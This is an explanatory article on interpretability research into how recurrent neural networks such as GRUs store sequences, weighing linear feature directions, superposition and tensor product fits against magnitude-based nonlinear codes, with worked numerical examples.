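# Nonlinear structure in recurrent neural networks and the limits of linear feature decomposition

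## Recurrent networks, hidden states and linear features

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. This memory, called the hidden state, is a vector (a list of numbers) that the network updates at every step. RNNs were among the first networks that researchers applied to text and other sequences. They later became less widely used than transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, but structured state-space models, a newer recurrent family, have revived interest in them. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) note in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that these models are meant to replace the transformer's computationally intensive attention mechanism with recurrent connections.

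Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, want to know what a hidden state contains and in what form. An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of a network takes on for a given input, and activation space is the space of all such vectors. Most interpretability tools assume that a network stores each concept as a direction in that space, so anyone who knows the directions can split an activation into a weighted sum of them. The best-known counterexample comes from small RNNs that mark a token's position in a sequence by the size of a vector rather than its direction. How much this counterexample proves depends on the definitions of "feature", "linear" and "use", and the literature uses all three terms loosely.

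### The gated recurrent unit

An update rule defines an RNN:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that input, and $f$ is a learned function, the same at every step. Another function turns the state into an output, $y_t = g(h_t)$. The inputs are tokens (words, letters or arbitrary symbols), and the network looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding.

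RNNs are convenient to study because $f$ receives only the previous state and the current input, so anything the network remembers about earlier tokens must be in the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues trained their networks on the repeat task, in which the network reads some random tokens, such as b d a c, then a special start token, and must then write b d a c. It decodes autoregressively, meaning each output becomes the next input. The hidden state just after the network reads c is a bottleneck, because that one vector must hold the whole sequence.

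Early RNNs, often called Elman networks, overwrite their entire state at every step, and *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) names this as one of the main difficulties in training them. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, adds learned gates that control how much of the old state survives. Four equations define it:

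$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned in training. The vector $u_t$ is the candidate, the new content that can be written to the state, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into it. The update gate $z_t$ sets the blend of old state and candidate. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water.

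Suppose one coordinate of the old state is 0.8 and its candidate value is −0.4. The coordinate stays at 0.8 if the update gate is 0, becomes −0.4 if the gate is 1, and becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5 if the gate is 0.25. Over several steps, the factor $1 - z_t$ makes the old value decay. After three steps with the gate at 0.5, an eighth of it remains, apart from anything that re-enters through the candidate. Each coordinate has its own gate, so a GRU can freeze some coordinates while it overwrites others. It could therefore store each token in a separate set of coordinates, or store successive tokens in the same coordinates at different scales. The equations don't determine which it does.

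Papers use opposite conventions for the update gate. In Cho and colleagues' original description, a high gate preserves old content, whereas in the equations above it overwrites that content, as it does in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung and colleagues, 2014).

### Features as directions

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. A network stores a feature as a direction when it assigns the feature a fixed vector and adds that vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

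Take a plane, so that activations have two coordinates. Give "French" the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and they stand at right angles. If French is present at strength 3 and dog at strength 2, the activation is

$$3 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 2 \times (-0.8,\ 0.6) = (0.2,\ 3.6)$$

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, gives the feature's strength. For French this is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 3, and for dog it is −0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 2, which match the original strengths exactly. Neither coordinate alone equals either strength, so someone who inspected the two neurons one at a time would find each of them responding to both French and dogs, even though the dot products separate the two features completely.

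Now tilt the directions until the angle between them is 60 degrees, which makes their dot product 0.5. The same readout gives 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 for French and 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for dog. A text that mentions a dog at strength 2 and contains no French at all gets a French reading of 1. In general, for directions $w_i$ of length 1 and feature strengths $f_i$,

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

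The sum on the right is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features.

With two features in a plane, a different pair of reading directions would undo the tilt. Three features in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, and no linear readout recovers every combination of their strengths. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this. They trained a model to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was only rarely active, the model stored more than two and let their directions overlap. Overlap is worthwhile for rare features because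 they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so every pair has dot product −0.5, and features can have only positive strengths. If a single feature is active at strength $t$, reading the activation along each direction gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

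In superposition, a network encodes its features linearly, as a weighted sum, but it may need a nonlinear step to recover them without interference.

### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. The researcher must choose the property in advance. To test whether a GRU's final state holds the third token of the input, for example, a researcher collects final states from many sequences, labels each with its third token, fits the classifier, and tests it on unseen sequences. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue the information in language networks, such as whether a layer's activations reveal the length of a sentence.

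A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small model that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a vector of coefficients, typically $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$, with one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary. (This $z$ has nothing to do with the update gate.) Its decoder multiplies each direction, or atom, by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $Dz$. Training minimises

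$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Designers usually fix the length of each atom at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its coefficients and lengthening its atoms to match, without making the coefficients any sparser. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a dictionary of 13 million features from the language model Claude, some of which respond to particular neighbourhoods of San Francisco.

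An SAE's decoder can only add directions together, so the SAE returns a list of directions for any input. The existence of this list is therefore not evidence that the network stores its information as a sum of directions. The size of the reconstruction error is some evidence, as is the change in the network's behaviour when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even in networks without superposition.

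Researchers use probes and SAEs only to observe activations. In an intervention, they change an activation to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In one well-known example, researchers found a direction in a language model's activations that they could use to push the model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one, since the model may also encode refusal elsewhere and in other shapes.

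An interchange intervention is a stricter test. Instead of adding a vector that the researcher made up, it replaces part of one input's activation with the same part of another's. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first and third tokens in the repeat task each occupy their own subspace of the final state, a subspace being a flat slice through the origin such as a line or a plane. In an example from Csordás and colleagues, the base input is X d Y c and the source input is b 4 a 1. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, overwrites the two subspaces in the base's final state with their values from the source's final state, leaves the rest unchanged, and lets the network decode. If the hypothesis is right, the network writes b d a c, a sequence that it read in neither run. If the subspaces are wrong or don't exist, the output will usually be something else.

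### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these tools assume the linear representation hypothesis. In Elhage and colleagues' widely cited version, a representation is linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions weighted by the features' values. They expected this mainly because neural networks consist mostly of linear maps with simple nonlinear functions in between, so a direction is the easiest form for the next layer to use. They granted that a network with several layers could construct and decode a nonlinear code, and offered only an intuition that such codes would generally be inefficient. They also noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a good deal for the magnitude code.

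Csordás and colleagues split the hypothesis into the claim that networks represent features as directions and the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. A network could violate the second claim and still add its features together, as it might when storing compass headings. A single line represents headings poorly because 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours on the compass but would lie at opposite ends of the line. A circle keeps them adjacent but takes up two dimensions. A network that stored headings on a circle could still add the heading's plane to its other features just as it adds directions. Engels and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models contain features that no single dimension can hold. Chris Olah of Anthropic replied that the original definition had conflated the two claims and that the additive behaviour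 was the one worth defending.

In a 2024 post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority that way. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. He argued that finding many linear features gives little evidence about the rest, and that a field that has succeeded with one kind of example risks treating it as the general case.

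Smith's case rests in part on the claim that a larger dictionary can give a worse understanding of a network. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough atoms could learn nine directions, one for each combination, instead of the six that the network actually uses. A deeper worry, which Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program may move its knights correctly because many circuits and heuristics interact, even though none of them represents the rule for knights. If much of a network's knowledge is tacit in this way, no dictionary of directions, however large, will list it. The argument shows that this is possible, but it doesn't estimate how much of a real network's knowledge is tacit, and it is hard to see what experiment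 would.

Smith separates both forms from a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand in isolation. A network could represent everything with directions and still use some of them for internal bookkeeping, like a loop counter in a program, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. This plan requires both the strong form and the single-meaning assumption, while using SAEs as an exploratory tool requires only the weak form and superposition.

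Whether a counterexample refutes the strong form depends on its exact wording. Csordás and colleagues take it to say that networks encode all concepts linearly, and one clear exception refutes that. Smith's version includes the words "or the vast majority", and a few small GRUs trained on an artificial task cannot refute a claim about the vast majority of features in networks generally. They can show that training sometimes produces a nonlinear code, which a method that looks only for directions would miss.

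### Presence, linear access and use

Much of the disagreement over recurrent networks comes from failing to distinguish whether an activation contains information, whether a linear map can extract it, and whether the network uses it in that form.

Presence is the least demanding criterion. Information is present in an activation if some decoder, however complicated, can predict that information better with the activation than without it. In the repeat task, a network that reproduces a random sequence must have had the tokens in its final hidden state, and everyone in the dispute agrees that they are there.

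Information can be present in an activation without being linearly accessible. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the activation is the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes mistakes only when both are active. It explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent at $p = 0.01$. The best linear decoder explains 50 per cent for any value of $p$, so a low linear probe score is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

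A probe may decode information that the network carries along but never uses, so a good score alone is not evidence of how the network computes its outputs. The GRU also does not have to store tokens in a linearly readable form in the state that researchers probe. It does compute each output from the current state with a linear map, followed by a function that turns scores into probabilities. But in the repeat task, the start token arrives between the end of the input and the first output, so every stored token goes through at least one more gated, nonlinear update before the network outputs it.

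Only an intervention can directly test whether a network uses a feature. Shi and colleagues therefore rank presence and access low on their scale of claims about features, and causal tests higher. They rank highest the explanations that correctly predict the effects of changes not used to fit them. However, an interchange intervention on subspaces tests only a hypothesis about subspaces. If it fails, the information may be in another form, or the search may have missed the right subspace.

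Researchers hold four views of how recurrent networks store what they read. The first is that the hidden state is a set of linear directions or subspaces, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The second is that at least some networks use a magnitude code, in which tokens share directions and differ in scale. Researchers who take the third view look for manifolds, curved shapes such as circles that need more than one dimension. Those who take the fourth focus on how the state changes from step to step rather than on stored items, because they see a recurrent network as primarily a dynamical system.

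## The case that recurrent networks store information in linear directions

On the linear view, each item a recurrent network reads adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, so the state is a sum with one term per item. This follows from algebra for networks with a linear update, but for GRUs it is an empirical claim. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers replaced a trained network's memory with such a sum and found that the outputs stayed almost entirely correct.

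### Unrolling a linear recurrence

Strip the gates and the tanh out of an RNN and a linear recurrence remains:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The recurrence matrix $A$ acts on the old state, and the input matrix $B$ acts on the new input. After one step the state is $Bx_1$. After two it is $ABx_1 + Bx_2$, and after three it is $A^2Bx_1 + ABx_2 + Bx_3$. Every further step multiplies what is already in the state by $A$ once more and adds a fresh term, so

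$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} A^s B\, x_{t-s}$$

Here $s$ is the age of an input, the number of steps since the network read it. If each input is a single number, $B$ is a vector $b$, and the state stores an input of age $s$ along the direction $d_s = A^s b$, scaled by the input's value.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, $b = (1, 0)$, and $A$ rotates the state a quarter-turn anticlockwise and shrinks it to 80 per cent of its length. The directions for inputs of age 0, 1 and 2 are then (1, 0), (0, 0.8) and (−0.64, 0). After the inputs 3 and 2, the state is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.8) = (2, 2.4), and each input can be recovered from one coordinate. A third input of 1 moves the state to (−0.92, 1.6). The first coordinate now mixes the newest and oldest inputs, and no linear readout can recover three arbitrary inputs from two coordinates.

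When the inputs are words instead of numbers, $x$ is a token's embedding and each combination of token and age has its own vector, $A^s B x$. The derivation is exact and applies to any network with a linear update, including many state-space models. However, the vectors for different ages don't have to point in different directions. If $A$ just halves the state at each step, a token's vectors all lie on one line and differ only in length.

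### Temporal superposition

If a network must remember more inputs than its state has dimensions, some of the directions representing those inputs have to overlap. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) call this temporal superposition in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, and study which overlaps training favours. They assume that features are directions, so their results concern how a network arranges its directions and are only indirect evidence that networks in general have them.

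In their main task, the network reads a stream of numbers and must output each one $k$ steps later. An input is nonzero with probability $p$, and the output of the linear network is $c \cdot h_t$ for a readout vector $c$. Write $a_s = c \cdot d_s$ for the weight that an input of age $s$ has in the output. At any step after the first $k$, the expected squared error is

$$p\nu (a_k - 1)^2 \;+\; p\nu \sum_{s \neq k} a_s^2 \;-\; 2p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq k} a_s \;+\; p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq s'} a_s a_{s'}$$

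where $\mu$ is the mean of the nonzero inputs and $\nu$ is the mean of their squares. The first term is smallest when the input that is due comes out at full strength. The second penalises projection interference, in which an input of the wrong age leaks into the output. The third rewards a little leakage, because the network has no bias term and can use leaked inputs to reproduce the average input. The last term covers composition interference, in which several inputs add up to something that looks like another input. It favours directions whose effects on the output cancel. Both of the last two terms carry a factor of $p^2$, so they fade as nonzero inputs become rarer.

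All four terms vanish if $a_k = 1$ and every other weight is zero. A state with $k + 1$ dimensions can achieve this by passing each input along a chain of perpendicular slots, reading it out at the last one and then dropping it. Two dimensions are too few for a delay of 2 or more, because $d_0$ and $d_1$ would both have to be perpendicular to $c$ and so would lie on one line. $A$ would map that line to itself, so $d_2$ would also lie on it, where the readout is zero.

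Sharma and colleagues trained two-dimensional linear networks on the task to see what they do instead. Early in training, all the directions line up with the readout. They then fan out in order of age and settle into a spiral, in which each step rotates an input and shrinks it towards the origin. The rotation brings the input to the readout at roughly the right time, and the shrinking removes it afterwards. The network has to shrink old inputs because otherwise, unless the weights satisfy an exact coincidence, its average error grows without limit as sequences lengthen. The evidence that a spiral is best is numerical. The researchers trained networks across a grid of recurrence matrices, for delays of 2 and 4 and three levels of sparsity, and the directions in the best network always formed a spiral.

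Networks also store fewer features when they must remember them for longer. With no delay, a two-dimensional network with ReLUs and five input features of declining importance stores all five in a pentagon, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. With a delay of one step it stores three, and with longer delays it eventually stores only the most important one. A feature that fades before its output is due does nothing to reduce the error, so the network either holds a feature for the full delay or doesn't store it.

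### When the readout or the update is nonlinear

A ReLU on the readout turns negative values into zero, so an input stored in a direction that points away from $c$ does not affect the output on its own. Half of the state space becomes an interference-free region where the network can keep inputs that are not yet due. This works only when inputs are rare, because a large negative contribution from a waiting input can cancel the positive contribution of the one that is due, wrongly making the output zero.

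The trained networks reflect this trade-off. When nonzero inputs are frequent, the directions between $d_0$ and $d_k$ span about 90 degrees, much as in the fully linear network. When nonzero inputs are rare, the directions span about 270 degrees and cross the whole interference-free region before they reach the readout. The change between these regimes is abrupt. Storage is linear in both, and only the reading is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues describe the general advantage of this arrangement. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once, whereas nonlinear sparse-recovery methods can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

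A ReLU inside the recurrence is a more serious departure because it lets the network forget abruptly. A linear update can only shrink an old input gradually, but a nonlinear one can push it into negative coordinates, where the ReLU zeroes it at the next step. In the sparse regime, the trained networks put nearly all the waiting inputs in the interference-free region and left only the due input outside it.

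However, the hidden state is no longer a sum of fixed directions. Sharma and colleagues say that a nonlinear update breaks the linear representation hypothesis in general, but they recover it in the limit where only one input in the network's memory is nonzero. A ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(xv) = x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ for any positive $x$, so that input's value passes through every step as a multiplier and the state is exactly $x\,d_s$. This fails with two inputs. If one contributes 3 to a coordinate and the other −2, the ReLU of the sum is 1, while the sum of the ReLUs is 3. The repeat task is far from this limit because a token arrives at every step and the state always holds several at once.

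The plots are also selective, generally showing the network with the lowest error out of many for each setting. When the researchers trained 1,000 networks of each type at various delays and sparsities, between 8 and 54 per cent met their criteria for the expected geometry, depending on the setting. They attribute the low rates partly to the difficulty of training with only two dimensions. Networks with 100 hidden units gave more consistent results. On a two-step delay with 75 features, which makes 225 combinations of feature and age, all 1,000 networks had negative average readings for the inputs that were not due.

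In a variant of the task, the network had to reproduce the sequence after a cue that came at an unpredictable time. Many networks then used something closer to a magnitude code, storing inputs along a shrinking line instead of a spiral, with age partly encoded by length. Sharma and colleagues call these results preliminary because two units are too few to solve the task properly. The results do suggest that the spiral depends on a fixed delay and is not a general property of recurrent networks.

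Neither the derivation nor these experiments cover the GRU. Its update can be unrolled too, and gives

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big( \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} (1 - z_j) \Big) \odot z_i \odot u_i$$

This is again a sum with one term per token. But the candidate $u_i$ depends on the tokens before token $i$, and the gates $z_j$ that later scale it depend on the tokens after token $i$, so the same token in the same position can contribute a different vector in every sequence. The linear view holds for a GRU only if training makes these dependencies small, or at least harmless, and whether it does has to be measured.

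### Binding contents to positions

To test whether a network encodes its input as a sum of vectors, we have to specify which vectors are added. A plain sum of word vectors ignores word order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which would get the same encoding. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and one solution is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation (1990). It gives each content item (the filler) a vector $f$ and each position (the role) a vector $r$, multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$ to get a matrix $f \otimes r$, and adds up the matrices.

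For a list of two words, let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (0, 3), and let the first and second positions be (1, 0) and (1, 1). The list "cats, dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The reversed list has the rows (2, 2) and (4, 1), so the encoding preserves order. We can recover the first word of the original list by multiplying its matrix by (1, −1), a vector whose dot product is 1 with the first position and 0 with the second. The result is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". This step, called unbinding, is linear, and it is exact whenever the position vectors are linearly independent.

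To compare such a matrix with a hidden state, researchers flatten it into a vector and apply a learned linear map $W$ and a constant $b$:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Each token-position pair therefore contributes a fixed vector to the state. The state of a linear recurrence has exactly this form if position means the number of steps since the network read the token.

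McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, were the first to fit the formula, without the constant, to trained GRUs. Their networks had 60 hidden units and learned to reproduce sequences of one to six digits with an accuracy of 0.999. The researchers fitted the formula to the encoder's final states, replaced the encoder with the fitted version, and ran the original decoder on its output without further training. The share of correct outputs, which they call substitution accuracy, measures how well the approximation preserves the information the decoder uses.

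Substitution accuracy depended heavily on how they numbered the positions. It was 0.87 when they counted from the left, 0.11 when they counted from the right, and over 0.99 when they gave each digit both numbers. The last scheme is also the most flexible, because it amounts to a separate set of positions for every sequence length, which gives it 21 roles, while the other two have six each.

A digit's position from the right is its age when the encoder finishes, so counting from the right would have fitted perfectly if the network worked like the unrolled linear recurrence. That scheme failed, so these GRUs evidently did not store digits by age. If their states are additive, that is because of what their gates learned, not because of the algebra of the linear case.

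### Replacing the memory of larger networks

The most direct evidence for the linear view of gated networks comes from Zhang and McCoy's *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). They trained simple RNNs, GRUs and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, an older gated design with a second memory vector) to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Every network had 256 hidden units and reached perfect accuracy. They fitted a tensor product representation to each encoder's final state, using both memory vectors for the LSTMs, and trained linear probes to read the token at each position.

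| Network and task | Variance explained by the fit (R²) | Correct sequences after substitution | Least accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN, copy | 0.9853 | 100% | 99.78% (position 3) |
| Simple RNN, reverse | 0.8325 | 100% | 100% (all positions) |
| LSTM, copy | 0.9754 | 100% | 85.14% (position 5) |
| LSTM, reverse | 0.9721 | 99.98% | 65.86% (position 1) |
| GRU, copy | 0.9343 | 99.90% | 94.32% (position 5) |
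| GRU, reverse | 0.9311 | 99.96% | 58.70% (position 1) |

On average, the fits explained 93.85 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, and the decoders produced the whole sequence correctly from the fitted state 99.97 per cent of the time. This strongly supports additivity, because it shows that decoding almost never requires the part of a token's contribution that the gates make dependent on its neighbours.

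A second test reaches a similar result without fitting anything. If states are sums, the state for 2 1 7, minus the state for 3 1 0, plus the state for 3 5 0, should be close to the state for 2 5 7, because the 3s and 0s cancel and the 5 replaces the 1. In the actual test, which used six-token sequences, the nearest candidate was the right one in 99.2 per cent of cases. The test was not trivial, because the candidates included the starting sequence, which differs from the correct answer in at most three tokens.

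The fits are weaker evidence that the networks build these contributions systematically from separate content and position vectors. Zhang and McCoy gave their fillers and roles 64 dimensions each, far more than 20 tokens and six positions need, and did not constrain the map $W$. The formula can therefore assign any vector to each of the 120 pairings of token and position. A good fit shows that the contributions add up, but a lookup table of 120 unrelated vectors would fit just as well.

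To address this, they removed one token per position from the fitting data, then tested on sequences with at least one of these missing token-position pairings, for which a lookup table would have no entry. Substitution accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for the simple RNNs and was 96 and 95 per cent for the LSTMs, but it fell to 82 per cent for the copying GRU and 91 per cent for the reversing one. So the GRUs largely reuse a token's vector across positions, though less regularly than the simple RNNs.

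The probe results are harder to reconcile with the linear view. If the fit were exact and the 120 vectors sufficiently independent, a linear probe could read every token perfectly. The networks had 256 dimensions, more than the 6 × 19 = 114 needed, apart from a constant, to represent one of 20 tokens in each of six positions. Yet the probe for the first token in the reversing GRU was right only 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing and 100 per cent for the decoder. The weakest probes in the gated networks are generally for tokens that the decoder must output late, which are the first tokens when it reverses the sequence and the later ones when it copies.

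Some of the shortfall may come from the probes. Zhang and McCoy also derived linear probes from their fits, by approximately inverting $W$ and unbinding the position. For the first token in the reversing LSTM, the derived probe scored 75.62 per cent, about ten points more than the trained one. Both probes are linear, so the trained one was not the best linear readout, and the table's figures are lower bounds on what a linear probe could achieve. On the reversing GRU, though, the derived probe scored 57.34 per cent, slightly less than the trained one.

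Another possible explanation for the weak probes is that some tokens contribute vectors so short that the unexplained 7 per cent of the variance swamps them. A decoder could amplify such a token over several nonlinear steps before having to output it, while a probe applies only one linear map. An additive fit is compatible with this, since it leaves open whether positions differ in direction or only in scale. Zhang and McCoy take the weak probes as support for tensor products, which spread a variable over several dimensions. That explains why no single direction is enough, but not why a probe with access to all 256 dimensions falls short.

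Replacing the whole state also shows only that the decoder accepts a sum, not that it uses the terms separately. Editing one term and leaving the rest alone is a better test, and McCoy and colleagues (2026) report that such edits work. In one example, they changed the position bound to "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

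The recurrent networks in these studies are all small, and their tasks involve only tokens and positions. Those with 256 units also had more dimensions than they needed, so one would expect them to use a linear code. Csordás and colleagues likewise found linear subspaces in their larger GRUs. Additive fits explain less of the variance when the inputs are less artificial. Zhang and McCoy applied the method to three transformer language models reading simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the subject, verb and object as roles. The fits explained between 64 and 74 per cent of the variance in the final-layer state at the full stop, even though the sentences varied in only three places.

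### The choice of variables

Linear methods can fail because researchers look for the wrong variables. In the best-known example, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear probes did well, so the network seemed to store the board nonlinearly.

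In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked after all when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and representing pieces this way lets it apply the same rules to either side. The researchers could also change the network's predicted moves by pushing its activations along the directions they had found.

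The first description made a linear code look nonlinear because a piece's color depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $q$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black when $mq = 1$ and white when $mq = -1$. If a network stores $m$ and $q$ along separate directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with black at one pair of opposite corners and white at the other. No straight line separates black from white, although one line separates the two values of $m$.

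Defenders of the linear view can therefore answer almost any apparent counterexample by suggesting that researchers haven't yet found the right variables. This is sometimes correct, as in the Othello case. The suggestion can be tested if its defenders name specific variables, but otherwise it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute.

The same problem affects the successes. Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles by hand, and the right choice was obvious. Every sequence had six tokens, so counting from the left was equivalent to counting from the right, a choice that had mattered a great deal in 2018. Researchers who study a language model rarely have a list of fillers and roles to start from. The results were much less clear in the 2018 experiments on networks trained on natural sentences. McCoy and colleagues found that a representation that ignored word order did nearly as well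 as any of the structured ones on most tasks. On a test of logical inference between sentences, every scheme they tried was a poor fit for one of the four models, an LSTM called Skip-thought.

McCoy and colleagues had a similar failure with digits. A GRU that read the sequence in both directions reproduced it with an accuracy of only 0.83, and none of their six schemes for numbering positions approximated its states well. They suggest that the network may have used a role scheme they did not try, encoded order in some way other than a tensor product, or never learned a robust encoding of order. The fits do not show which explanation is correct.

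## The case for nonlinear codes: order stored by magnitude

A hidden state can be a sum with one term per token and still have no direction that belongs to a single position. Suppose a network always writes the token b along the same line, at full length if b came first and at about a sixth of that length if b came third. The state's component along that line then combines the contributions from every position where b occurred. Csordás and colleagues found that their smallest GRUs store sequences in roughly this way. They call this an onion representation because the network recovers the tokens layer by layer, starting with the one stored at the largest magnitude. They arrived at this explanation after two linear ones failed on the same networks.

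### The networks and the task

The researchers generated one million random sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn with replacement from 30 symbols. They trained GRUs with 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 units to repeat these sequences, with five training runs for each size. Each network used the same weights to read and repeat a sequence, and only mistakes in the repeated sequence counted. On 5,000 new sequences, the 48-unit networks repeated 95 per cent perfectly and the 64-unit networks 97 per cent. The larger networks all scored 100 per cent after rounding.

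These scores are hard to achieve because one wrong token makes the whole sequence count as wrong, and most of the test sequences must have been fairly long. Only 27,930 different sequences of up to three tokens exist, and a million training examples would cover nearly all of them, so almost every unseen test sequence had at least four tokens.

### Two linear explanations

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace in the final hidden state. Csordás and colleagues tested it with interchange interventions. For example, if the network reads X d Y c and b 4 a 1, copying the contents of the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second hidden state into the first should make it write b d a c. They flipped a coin for each position to decide whether to swap it, so a typical test replaced about half the sequence at once.

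The subspaces need not line up with the coordinates of the state, so the researchers had to search for them. They learned a rotation matrix $R$, which expresses the state in new coordinates, and an assignment that gives each new coordinate to one position or to none. The edited state is

$$\hat h = R^\top \big( m \odot R\,h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m) \odot R\,h^{\text{base}} \big)$$

where $m$ is 1 for the coordinates of the swapped positions and 0 elsewhere. The GRU's weights stayed fixed while training adjusted $R$ and the assignment to make the network write the target sequence. This is a variant of a method called distributed alignment search. It lets positions have subspaces of different sizes, which could matter because every sequence has a first token and few have a ninth. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

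The search found separate subspaces in the largest networks. The swaps worked in 91 per cent of cases at 512 units and 100 per cent at 1,024, but in only 18 per cent at 256 and almost never below that.

The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of adjacent tokens. For b d a c, the pairs are bd, da and ac. This would be convenient for a network that receives its own outputs, since after writing d it can find the pair that begins with d and write the second token. Pairs alone aren't sufficient when tokens repeat, since b d b c contains two pairs that begin with b. The networks repeat such sequences correctly, so if they stored pairs, they would also need another mechanism.

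To change d to e in the sequence b d a c, an intervention on pairs has to replace both bd and da. The source sequence must have b e a in the same positions so that the neighbours of the changed token stay the same. The researchers changed only one token at a time in this test, because changing several at once would have replaced most of the state. The swaps worked in 97 per cent of cases with 256 units and 54 per cent with 128.

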